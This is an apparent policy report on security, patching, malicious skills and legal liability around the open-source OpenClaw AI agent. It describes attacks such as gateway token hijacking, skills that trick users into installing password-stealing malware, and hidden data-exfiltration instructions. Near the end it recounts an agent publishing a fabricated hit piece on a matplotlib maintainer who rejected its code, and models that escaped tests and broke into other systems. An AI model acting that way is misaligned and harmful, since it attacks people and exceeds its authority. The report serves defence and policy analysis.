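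The privacy risk is greater for agents than for most online services. A provider that linked a passport to an OpenClaw user's requests could build a detailed record of that person's email, finances and plans. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unclear how much of this monitoring privacy law allows.

A provider can reduce the privacy risk by keeping less data, but then it has less evidence to check when someone reports abuse. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply to have their content excluded. Another option is secure hardware that proves which model handled a request without exposing the text. Ansari estimated that this was two to three years away, since none of the four providers offered it through their model APIs.

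### Models spread across many private computers

Identity checks might also encourage people to use systems that have no provider. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that running open models on a large scale still takes specialised data centres, where governments can intervene. But they warn that a peer-to-peer network, in which private computers share the work without a central server, could leave nobody to hold responsible or order to stop.

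Early versions of such networks already exist. Ansari names Petals and Bittensor among the projects that spread a model's work over machines owned by different people. Each computer can hold part of the model, do its share of the calculation and pass the result to the next.

Running a large model across many people's computers is likely to be slow. Kimi K2.5 needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it would take at least 32 computers that each lent 16 gigabytes. If every token had to pass through all 32 in turn, and each handover took 30 milliseconds, one token would take almost a second and a 1,000-token reply about 16 minutes. An agent may need dozens of replies for a single task. Fewer, larger machines would be faster but easier for the authorities to find. The network would also need some way to protect users' data, since strangers' computers would be processing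 it.

Kryś and colleagues wrote mainly about training. Startups had already trained models with around 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, though these models performed worse than others of similar size. The researchers expected large data centres to remain important, but noted that developers were also working on decentralised ways to run models. For models running unsupervised on private machines, Ansari resorts to controls on the chips themselves, but new rules for chip sales would have little effect on computers people already own.

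## Can dangerous agent software be fixed or removed once people run it?

AI companies control only the model, but other people can change or withdraw the software around it. OpenClaw's maintainers can fix the program, ClawHub can delete malicious skills, and GitHub can take down the code. A fix helps only the people who install it. Deleting a skill or repository prevents new downloads from that source but doesn't remove copies already on people's machines.

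### From a bug report to an installed fix

In late January 2026 the security company DepthFirst found a flaw in OpenClaw that let a malicious website take over an agent. This was the flaw that Western Australia later warned its system administrators about. The maintainers fixed it within days in version 2026.1.29, and it became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026).

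Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, trace a similar attack through the code. OpenClaw let the agent choose which gateway address to connect to without checking it, so an attacker could trick the agent into connecting to a hostile server. The program sent its access token as soon as it connected. With that token, an attacker who could reach the real gateway could add programs to the list of those allowed to run without the owner's approval, and then run any command on the machine.

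The maintainers fixed all three steps. OpenClaw now accepts only gateway addresses that are on the user's own machine or that the user has configured, and a remote caller can no longer rewrite the approval list through that route. Each original design choice was reasonable if everyone involved was honest, which may be why nobody noticed the danger of combining them.

Once a fix is released, the owner has to install it. An early version of OpenClaw's guide, *Updating*, told users to rerun the website's installer or type an update command. Fixes came out so often that heise online's *Constant patching* advised people to check for updates regularly, if not daily.

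Waiting for a public warning before updating is risky. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.3.31 that let attackers get around the limit on password guesses. The public record appeared on 23 April, about three weeks after the fix became available, going by the version number. Delaying the announcement gives people time to update, but anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what the maintainers fixed.

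No public data show what share of OpenClaw's users installed a particular fix. The best clue is SecurityScorecard's scan on 9 February, about eleven days after the release of version 2026.1.29. The firm counted 40,214 exposed installations and flagged 12,812 of them, about 32%, as vulnerable to remote code execution. If those were the copies without the January fix, roughly two-thirds of the exposed installations had it. Other users may have updated at a different rate, since people who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably less careful than average.

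Some owners had a good reason to delay updating. OpenClaw's blog describes a "rough week" around two releases in late April, and in another post a developer explains why updates were hard to get right. Version 2.0 moved users' stored sessions into a database, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, told people to back up before upgrading. In July the project had announced a channel of longer-lived releases for people who need stability, which should make it easier to install security fixes without frequent changes to everything else.

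Automatic updates would reach more people, but if someone hijacked OpenClaw's releases, automatic updating would also deliver the malicious code to every machine that had it turned on. The University of Toronto advised turning off automatic downloads for applications that update through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, because attackers had taken over several packages there in late 2025.

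### What the 470 advisories reveal

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An advisory describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit in early February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more came by mid-April.

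| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 26% | Sends its token to an attacker's server |
| Chat connections | 119 | 25% | Trusts a sender's display name |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16% | Misses an abbreviated option |
| Running tools | 69 | 15% | Reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8% | Gives the agent control of Docker |
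| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6% | Writes files to the wrong place during installation |
| Text supplied to the model | 11 | 2% | Presents Slack channel details as instructions |
| Everything else | 6 | 1% | Treats another agent's message as the owner's |

One mistake can spread through a project, as it did in OpenClaw's chat connections. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, an owner could allow only "alice" to give the agent orders. OpenClaw checked her permanent ID, but it also accepted her display name, so any user could give it orders by changing their display name to "alice". Developers had written the connections for different services separately, and thirteen advisories described this kind of error.

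The Telegram fix was to accept only permanent numeric IDs. That alone would have locked out people whose settings listed usernames, so the maintainers also wrote a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the right ID. Without such a tool, users can mistake a security update for a fault.

The problem with the command rules was harder to fix. An owner might let the agent use the sorting program `sort` but forbid its `--compress-program` option, which can start another program. OpenClaw checked for that exact text, but `sort` also accepts the shorter `--compress-prog`. The maintainers changed OpenClaw to expand abbreviations, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that matching text will keep failing unless the filter also accounts for how the computer will interpret a command. OpenClaw's security roadmap of May 2026 describes some progress on this. The approval check now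 examines commands hidden inside other common commands, and 148 automated rules search new code for the kinds of mistake found in earlier reports.

Most of these advisories describe familiar software bugs that a patch can remove. Malicious instructions in emails or web pages could still be a serious danger, even though only 11 advisories concern text supplied to the model. An advisory usually describes something a maintainer can repair, and nobody has a patch that makes a model reliably ignore such instructions.

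The maintainers had to sort through many invalid reports. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counted 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April, of which the project had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The 470 in the study are probably the ones published by mid-April. Of 109 reports marked critical, the maintainers had rejected 95, or 87%. Some rejected reports merely stated that plug-ins run code, or that someone who already has the token can use it.

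OpenClaw decides which complaints about its own software are valid, which gives it an incentive to reject them. It judges reports against a written trust model in which each agent serves one trusted person. Steinberger used the same reasoning to criticize *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that the researchers had disabled the safeguards and given strangers access to agents with broad powers.

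That is a fair reply about shared agents, but it doesn't fully address private ones. A private agent that sorts its owner's email still reads text from strangers, even if only the owner can give it orders. The security firm Trail of Bits has since audited the project through an OpenAI programme, which provides a useful outside check on the maintainers' judgement.

### Why defaults reach more people than advice

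Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, noted that security guidance for OpenClaw existed but that average users were unlikely to understand the issues fully. A default setting protects people who never read the guidance.

Suppose 100,000 people run an agent. If a warning to switch to a safer setting reaches 30% of them and a third of those act on it, 10,000 copies become safer. If the maintainers instead release an update that turns the setting on by default, 60% of users install it and 10% of those turn the setting off, 54,000 copies become safer. New users also start with the setting on. The 54,000 figure assumes that the update changes existing installations, but many programs keep a user's old settings, and in those programs a new default protects only new users.

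The best defaults require almost no effort from the user. After an early update, OpenClaw automatically created an access token if the owner had not set one, according to the personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev. Few people would bother to undo that. According to both GitLab's advisory list and Censys, the gateway also accepts only local connections by default.

Restrictions on what the agent may do are harder to keep in place because owners notice them every day. The maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on the agent's working folder brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents. According to the OpenClaw roadmap, requests for approval arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking.

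One option is to ask users for approval less often. OpenClaw has added an optional mode that applies the owner's rules first, then sends low-risk commands outside those rules to an automatic reviewer and the rest to people. If the reviewer is accurate, users may start reading the few requests they still get. If it isn't, the mode will have replaced users' own weak checks with automatic ones that fail without their noticing.

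### Was version 2.0 safe by default?

In August 2026 The Register criticised OpenClaw for still leaving important protections off by default. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that version 2.0 left sandboxing off. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach, so a malicious skill or a misleading email can do far more damage without one.

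The maintainers had practical reasons for leaving OpenClaw's sandbox off. It needs Docker, a separate program that many home users don't have, and version 2.0 was supposed to make installation easier. A sandboxed agent also can't reach some of the files its owner wants it to work on. Steinberger has argued that most of the project's hardening targets threats from multiple users, which most owners never face, and has advised groups and companies to turn sandboxing on.

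The criticism is still largely right. The gateway's safer defaults protect against strangers who try to connect, but not against a malicious skill that the user installs. Home users are also the least likely to know that they should add a sandbox. As a compromise, OpenClaw could isolate unfamiliar skills by default but not the owner's own tasks, though it would then have to include the isolation in its ordinary installer.

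Even a sandbox protects the machine only if its settings are safe. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw originally passed sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so a bad setting could give the agent control of Docker and, through it, the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before.

Companies have another option in OpenClaw Enterprise, which the foundation announced on 29 September. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, describes a system for running many agents with firm barriers between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions and records for auditors. Lin also says most organisations' IT departments currently ban agents like OpenClaw by default. When announced, the software had not reached version 1.0 and was suitable for internal pilots, which Red Hat and OpenAI were already running.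 A company with an IT department can install and supervise such a system, but the system offers little to someone running an agent on a Mac mini at home.

Some individuals use hardened variants such as NemoClaw and NanoClaw. SecurityWeek describes a critic who gave up on warnings and built SecureClaw, a tool for hardening OpenClaw. These products work best for people already worried enough to look for them. They would prevent more harm if cloud companies and paid installers used them for customers who had never thought about security.

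### ClawHavoc and the malicious skills

ClawHavoc was a campaign that filled ClawHub with malicious skills in early 2026. Many were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or downloading videos. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, and that program was malware that stole passwords.

Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed one skill that worked this way. It was supposed to fetch data from Yahoo Finance, and its instructions listed a utility named "openclawcli" as a requirement. Windows users had to download the utility from a GitHub page, while Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site, and that command fetched a script from the attacker's server. The skill had no finance features. The agent passed on the instructions as if they were legitimate, and the owner ran the malware directly, so OpenClaw's rules for approving commands never applied.

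Reports of the campaign give three main totals, 341, 824 and 1,184. They count different things, and adding them would count many skills more than once.

| When | Malicious skills | Skills examined | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | Koi Security's audit of ClawHub |
| Later in February | more than 824 | more than 10,700 | A later count, after ClawHub had grown |
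| February | 1,184 | not comparable | Antiy's total of malicious skills that had ever appeared, including deleted ones |
| 20 April | 627 | 66,157 | Skills confirmed by hand in a copy of the registry |

Koi Security attributed nearly all of the 341 malicious skills it counted to ClawHavoc. The share of malicious skills fell from about 12% in the first count to 8% in the second and 1% in April. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the first two counts and supplies the last. Most of the fall came from the registry's growth, and the researchers also used different methods, so the fall doesn't show that attackers had given up.

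Counts of dangerous skills are much higher when they include any security issue, not just confirmed malicious payloads. Zhao and colleagues cite the security company Snyk, which examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry. Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills but confirmed a malicious payload in only 76. Counting all 1,467 as deliberate attacks would overstate the number of attacks by a factor of about nineteen.

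### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub now checks uploads with several scanners and human moderators. Scanning a skill is difficult because the harm may come from the combination of its instructions and its code. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files that tells the agent to always run a "backup" script at the end. The script sends the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like ordinary caution, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a scanner has to examine the instruction and the script together to detect the theft.

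They tested their own scanner, SCS, and seven others on 117 malicious skills and 117 harmless ones. Six of the eight use a language model, so the researchers ran each of those with five models and averaged the results. The table includes Nvidia's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, both of which ClawHub has adopted.

| Scanner | Malicious skills it caught | Share of its warnings that were correct |
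|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95% | 80% |
| MalSkills | 94% | 62% |
| Skill-Scanner | 90% | 63% |
| SkillSpector | 88% | 63% |
| A.I.G | 84% | 82% |
| SkillLeakBench | 47% | 74% |
| MASB | 36% | 66% |

The choice of model also mattered, with A.I.G catching 94% of malicious skills using GPT-5.4 but about 62% using the open-weights GPT-OSS-120B. SCS did best overall, but its inventors also assembled the test, and independent researchers might find that it performs worse.

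False alarms are a bigger problem in a real registry than in this test, where half the skills were malicious. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The scanner would raise 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran SCS on the April copy of ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 skills. They tested and reviewed those by hand and confirmed 627, about a quarter.

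The true number was probably higher than 627 because the researchers did not review the skills that SCS passed. False warnings also take up moderators' time. Steinberger said ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues in the month before 30 April, including about 460 appeals from authors whose skills an automatic check had wrongly marked suspicious. Combining scanners can help if they make different mistakes, but a registry that blocks everything any scanner flags will reject many legitimate skills.

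### What happened after the skills were removed

On 15 July, Zhao and colleagues looked up the 627 malicious skills again through ClawHub's public interface and found that 604, about 96%, were gone. Of the 23 still identifiable, the registry had labelled 19 malicious and four suspicious.

Much of that success came from dealing with two publishers, who had uploaded 354 and 198 of the malicious skills, together 88% of the total. All of theirs had disappeared. Of the 75 skills from everyone else, 23, or 31%, were still listed. Deleting a mass uploader's skills is relatively easy once someone has noticed the account, but a single malicious skill from an unremarkable account is harder to find.

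The two checks were 86 days apart, so the results also don't show when a skill was deleted in between. One deleted on 21 April looks the same as one deleted on 14 July. If people install a malicious skill 50 times a day, removing it after two days leaves 100 copies in use, while removing it after sixty leaves 3,000. Without dates and installation counts, nobody can tell which is closer to what happened.

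Publishers can also upload a removed skill again from a new account, under another name or with slightly different text. Hash matching would miss the altered copies, as it does with banned image models. The July check looked for the records of known skills, so it would have missed any that had returned in another form. Two accounts published 552 malicious skills, which suggests that uploading them took very little effort, at least for a while.

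Copies that are already installed are the hardest to fix or remove. When ClawHub deletes a skill, the folder stays on the owner's machine. Under the OpenClaw roadmap, the program should use ClawHub's safety labels when it installs or updates a plug-in, and refuse to install any that ClawHub has quarantined. An owner who never updates may get no warning. Skills and plug-ins from GitHub, a private registry or a file sent by a friend can be installed without going through ClawHub's checks.

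Deleting the folder may not be enough either. An owner who installed the fake finance utility and then removed the skill would still have the malware, and the thief would still have any passwords the malware had copied. A malicious skill can also leave false entries in the agent's memory, a kind of tampering that Wang and colleagues tested. The security vendor Admin By Request advised people to treat any skill installed from ClawHub before mid-February 2026 as untrusted until they had verified it. Someone who found a malicious skill would also need to check the machine and change their passwords.

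ClawHub could contact affected owners directly if it knew who they were, but self-hosted software often leaves no record of its owners. Each copy of OpenClaw could instead regularly download a list of revoked skills and disable any that are installed. This would be less intrusive because the registry would not have to learn what anyone had installed. It would miss altered copies and owners who switched the check off, but it would reach people who don't follow security news.

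### What takedowns did to youtube-dl and Tornado Cash

In its October 2020 complaint about youtube-dl, the recording industry argued that the program got around YouTube's technical protections. It also pointed out that the code's tests used links to copyrighted songs.

GitHub restored the original about three and a half weeks after removing it. By then, people had copied it hundreds of times. EFF had argued that the program did not break any protection, and the developers had replaced the disputed tests. GitHub also promised to have technical and legal experts review such complaints in future and created a million-dollar fund to defend developers. The takedown disrupted the project's work for a few weeks but did not make the program hard to get.

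In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency from many people to hide where the money came from. Criminals had used it to launder stolen funds. GitHub then removed its code and suspended the accounts of several of its developers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy of the code on GitHub for teaching and research, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

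In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not stop Americans from publishing or discussing the code, and GitHub restored the repositories. Tornado Cash's core programs had kept running because they were on the Ethereum blockchain and nobody could change them. Use of the service fell sharply at first, probably because people feared breaking the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

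OpenClaw would be at least as hard to erase. It had about 81,000 forks on GitHub in late August 2026. A takedown would also interrupt security fixes, since the maintainers use GitHub to receive security reports and publish repairs. Existing agents would keep running with their existing flaws. People looking for a new copy might turn to unofficial sites, where attackers could offer a fake one.

Code hosts can do more good by quickly removing malicious downloads than by removing a popular agent that most people use legally. The fake finance skill relied on files stored on GitHub and a text-sharing site, so removing those files would have stopped new infections even if the skill stayed on ClawHub. The attacker could upload the files elsewhere but would then have to change the links, and honest users have no reason to preserve copies of a program that steals passwords.

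### Who controls the project?

OpenClaw's foundation has staff but still depends heavily on volunteers, most of whom have other jobs. The project's security programme describes their contributions as "their best effort" (OpenClaw). Steinberger used to publish every release alone. By April a second foundation employee shared the work, and each release had to pass automated tests and get a person's approval. These changes make a careless or malicious release less likely, but a few people are still responsible for software that runs on a great many machines.

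Companies provide much of the security work. Tencent pays maintainers and shares reports of flaws, and Red Hat has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation. Microsoft and Nvidia also contribute. These companies build products on OpenClaw or run it for customers, so they have a reason to fix it, but they may care more about the needs of large organisations than about safer settings for home users.

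OpenAI has the most influence of any sponsor. It donates money and supplies access to its models and a tool that looks for security flaws. It also employs the project's main decision-maker, Steinberger, who runs its Claw Labs team. OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which later gave it to the foundation.

The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent. The program still works with rival companies' models, and the MIT licence would let other developers continue the project without OpenAI if the company broke that promise. But sponsorship can shape a project in less obvious ways. One of OpenClaw's better answers to approval fatigue was a separate agent that reviews risky actions. It came from OpenAI's Codex and was available only to people using OpenAI, so someone who switches to another model to avoid depending on OpenAI may lose that safety feature.

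Whoever leads the project can decide which reports count as flaws, which settings are on by default and which skills ClawHub carries. Regulators should raise these choices with the foundation, whatever the law eventually requires of maintainers. Users can still avoid a new restriction they dislike, so the maintainers' influence depends on people still wanting their updates. That influence is greatest for changes that make an agent safer without making it less useful.

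## Who is legally responsible when every user runs a copy?

OpenClaw's maintainers, ClawHub and the AI companies can all make an agent safer, but the law may not require any of them to pay when one causes harm. Suppose a hobbyist in Europe uses an OpenClaw agent at home to book a holiday with a friend, who has emailed the hobbyist a scan of her passport. The agent runs on a company's model through an API and fills in booking forms using a free skill written by a volunteer. An ambiguous line in the skill leads the agent to put the scan on a public web page. A fraudster finds the scan and uses it to take out a loan in the friend's name.

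The friend could try to claim against the hobbyist, the author of the skill, OpenClaw's volunteer maintainers, the foundation behind the project or the model provider. Her chances against each depend heavily on whether that party was acting as a business.

### The hobbyist

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides most duties between "providers" and "deployers". Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses an agent to book a holiday therefore has no duties as a deployer, but could become a provider by publishing an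 agent.

The AI Act would not compensate the friend in any case, because regulators enforce it through fines and orders. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI systems claim damages, but withdrew it in 2025.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives victims a right to compensation, but it does not cover what a private person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Keeping a friend's passport scan for a trip probably falls under this exemption.

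The exemption may not cover putting it on a public web page. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish parish worker could not rely on an earlier version of this exemption after describing colleagues on a personal website, because anyone on the internet could read it. Lindqvist published the information on purpose, whereas the hobbyist did not know the page existed, so it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's accident in the same way. If the exemption applied, the friend would have to rely on national negligence law and show that the hobbyist had been careless, for example by giving a stranger's skill access to a whole mailbox.

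### The skill's author and the maintainers

The GDPR gives duties to those who decide how and why to use personal data, and to those who handle it for them. Someone who only writes the software normally does neither, and the skill's author never saw the passport scan. The author would have duties if the skill sent copies of the scan to their own server, as a malicious skill might.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices, but only for products supplied as part of a commercial activity. A developer can act commercially without charging for the software, for example by planning to sell other services through it or by requiring personal data for purposes such as advertising. A volunteer who only gives a skill away is not acting commercially. The Act also defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only English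 instructions might not count as software, even though it can steer an agent as effectively as code can.

OpenClaw's volunteers have an additional exclusion, because the Act does not apply to people who contribute code to a free project they are not responsible for. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the Commission's draft linked responsibility to publishing and controlling a project, and permission to change the code was not enough. The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026, but it is not legally binding (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)).

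The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion applies to the skill and probably to OpenClaw.

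The friend would have trouble claiming under the directive even without that exclusion. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not a privacy violation or a purely financial loss on its own. If the agent had deleted her family photographs from a shared folder, that would be a kind of damage the directive covers.

The hobbyist accepted the MIT licence's disclaimer of liability by using OpenClaw, but the friend never did, so it should not prevent her from suing the maintainers for negligence. She would still have to persuade a court that unpaid programmers owed a duty of care to a stranger whose passport someone else had given to the agent.

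### Is the foundation a steward or a manufacturer?

The Cyber Resilience Act has a category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that systematically support free software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. A steward must be a legal person such as a company or foundation, so an individual volunteer cannot be one. OpenClaw's foundation seems to fit, since it has its own staff and companies that build products on OpenClaw support its work.

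A steward must have a documented security policy, encourage developers to handle flaws properly and cooperate with regulators. If it fails, the authorities can require corrective action, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. The Act exempts stewards from its fines, and their duties would not require the foundation to compensate the friend.

Manufacturers have much heavier duties. They must assess their products' risks, design them securely and fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Stewards that take part in development will have to report such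 flaws too, but under Article 24, which applies only from 11 December 2027. On a plain reading, the foundation therefore does not yet have to report anything.

The foundation might count as a manufacturer if it made money from OpenClaw. It now develops OpenClaw Enterprise, and Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance treats offering a paid enterprise edition as a commercial activity. But under the Act's introductory text, development by a non-profit is not commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims. If the foundation began charging for OpenClaw Enterprise, its status might therefore depend on how it spent the earnings.

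A company that sold a box with OpenClaw preinstalled, like the ones Shenzhen's Longgang district offered to subsidise, would clearly count as a manufacturer under EU law. It would have to check the free components it used, tell the maintainers about any flaw it found in them and share its fix. Home users without the box could then get that fix in the next OpenClaw release. A company that substantially modified the program and supplied the result commercially would have the same duties for the parts its changes affected, and for the whole product if those changes affected its overall security.

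### The model provider

The model provider is the easiest party to find and the best able to pay. The GDPR's household exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for people's private activities, so the provider must protect any personal data in the requests it receives. But in this case, the passport leaked from outside the provider's systems, after the harness had carried out a tool request returned by the model.

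Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a model's provider generally can't be held liable for risks that arise only from how someone applies the model. One exception would be a provider that failed to warn users about known limitations. The friend could argue that the provider knew its model followed ambiguous instructions too readily. The provider would blame the wording of the skill and the permissions the hobbyist had granted.

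To settle such disputes, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original version of a model, so that investigators can test whether a harmful output came from the model or from later changes. This would be harder with an agent, because investigators would also need the agent's memory, the skill and the results of earlier tool calls as they were at the time, and the hobbyist might have deleted them.

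### If a travel agency had run the agent

A travel agency that used the same AI agent to book the trip could not claim the household exemption. It would have had to secure the passport scan. After the leak, it would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and it would have to warn the friend if the leak put her at high risk. The Dutch authority's February warning therefore had more force for organisations than for people at home.

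The friend's claim would also be simpler. Once she showed that the agency had broken the rules and caused her loss, it would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not in any way responsible. She would not need to work out whether the skill, the harness or the model caused the problem. The agency could try to recover the money from OpenClaw's developers, but it had accepted the MIT licence and its disclaimer of liability. A business that builds on free software therefore takes on much of the risk that the software's authors have disclaimed.

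The agency would also be a deployer under the AI Act. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, Angie Jones explains that an agent's legal category depends on what it is used for rather than how powerful its model is. Using an agent to summarise documents may bring few legal duties, but the same agent could become high-risk if a company connected it to hiring records and asked it to rank applicants.

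The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not help developers much. Osborne notes that it excludes prohibited uses, high-risk systems and systems covered by the transparency rules, such as those that talk directly to people. It therefore mostly exempts systems whose developers had no duties anyway. Developers can also lose the exemption by charging for their AI components or otherwise making money from them.

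An OpenClaw agent that emails hotels interacts directly with people, so its provider must design it to disclose that it is AI, unless this is already obvious. But the provider is hard to identify, because OpenClaw arguably becomes an AI system only when someone connects a model to it. If the agency assembled the agent and put it into service under its own name, the agency may be both its provider and its deployer.

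EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. The main dates are now:

| Applies from | Rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems that interact with people |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Manufacturers |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: pay for damage from defective software | Manufacturers, for products placed on the market after this date |
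| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: rules for standalone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most remaining duties | Manufacturers and stewards |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers |

### The same leak in California

If everyone involved lived in California, the friend would probably sue the hobbyist for negligence. The state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*). The friend would have to show that the hobbyist owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused her loss.

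AB 316, a Californian law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). This applies to hobbyists as well as companies. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, and the law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault.

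So the hobbyist can't tell the court that the agent acted on its own, but can make much the same argument by saying that no reasonable person would have expected a form-filling skill to publish a passport. To address this problem for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, an article from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that courts use clear rules that favour victims when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, and examine what was foreseeable in a particular case only when deciding carelessness and causation.

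California's rules on shared fault can make a defendant pay all of a victim's economic loss, even if that defendant bears only a small share of the blame. Suppose the friend loses $20,000, and a jury puts 70% of the blame on the hobbyist, 20% on the skill's author and 10% on the model provider. If neither the hobbyist nor the author had any money, the provider could end up paying $20,000 rather than $2,000.

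Employers have to pay for harm their staff wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer was careful. A similar rule for agents would save the friend from having to prove that the hobbyist was careless. But an employer is liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to break (Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*). The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies could escape blame for mistakes by replacing their staff with AI.

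Other parts of American law fit the leak less well. Strict product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and applies to people in the business of supplying products. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for non-profits from many claims of ordinary negligence. It would probably protect volunteers working for OpenClaw's foundation, but not the foundation itself or the independent author of a skill.

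The main federal computer-misuse law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The travel agent did not break into anything. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list is a closer case, since it exploited a flaw in someone else's system, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that its owner intended this. The same problem arises with large companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, everyone knew who had been running them. Even so, Stan (2026) reported that August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who was liable.

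### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project required a human who understood each contribution. The agent then researched his past work and published a 1,100-word attack that mixed his real contributions with invented details and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

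Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that finding the computer it ran on was "impossible" in practice. Nobody has to register an OpenClaw agent, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator supervised it little, usually in messages of five to ten words, and often told it to answer people without asking first. After hearing about the negative reaction to the blog post attack, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post went up.

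The operator's statement is hard to check. In it, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but also writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably leaving out a "not". The agent's message logs could settle the question in court, but only the operator and perhaps the model providers had them.

Shambaugh tried to work out what had happened from the agent's public activity. The agent had worked for 59 hours with no long break and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that no human was typing (Shambaugh). Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. These are the victim's own estimates, but they take account of evidence on both sides.

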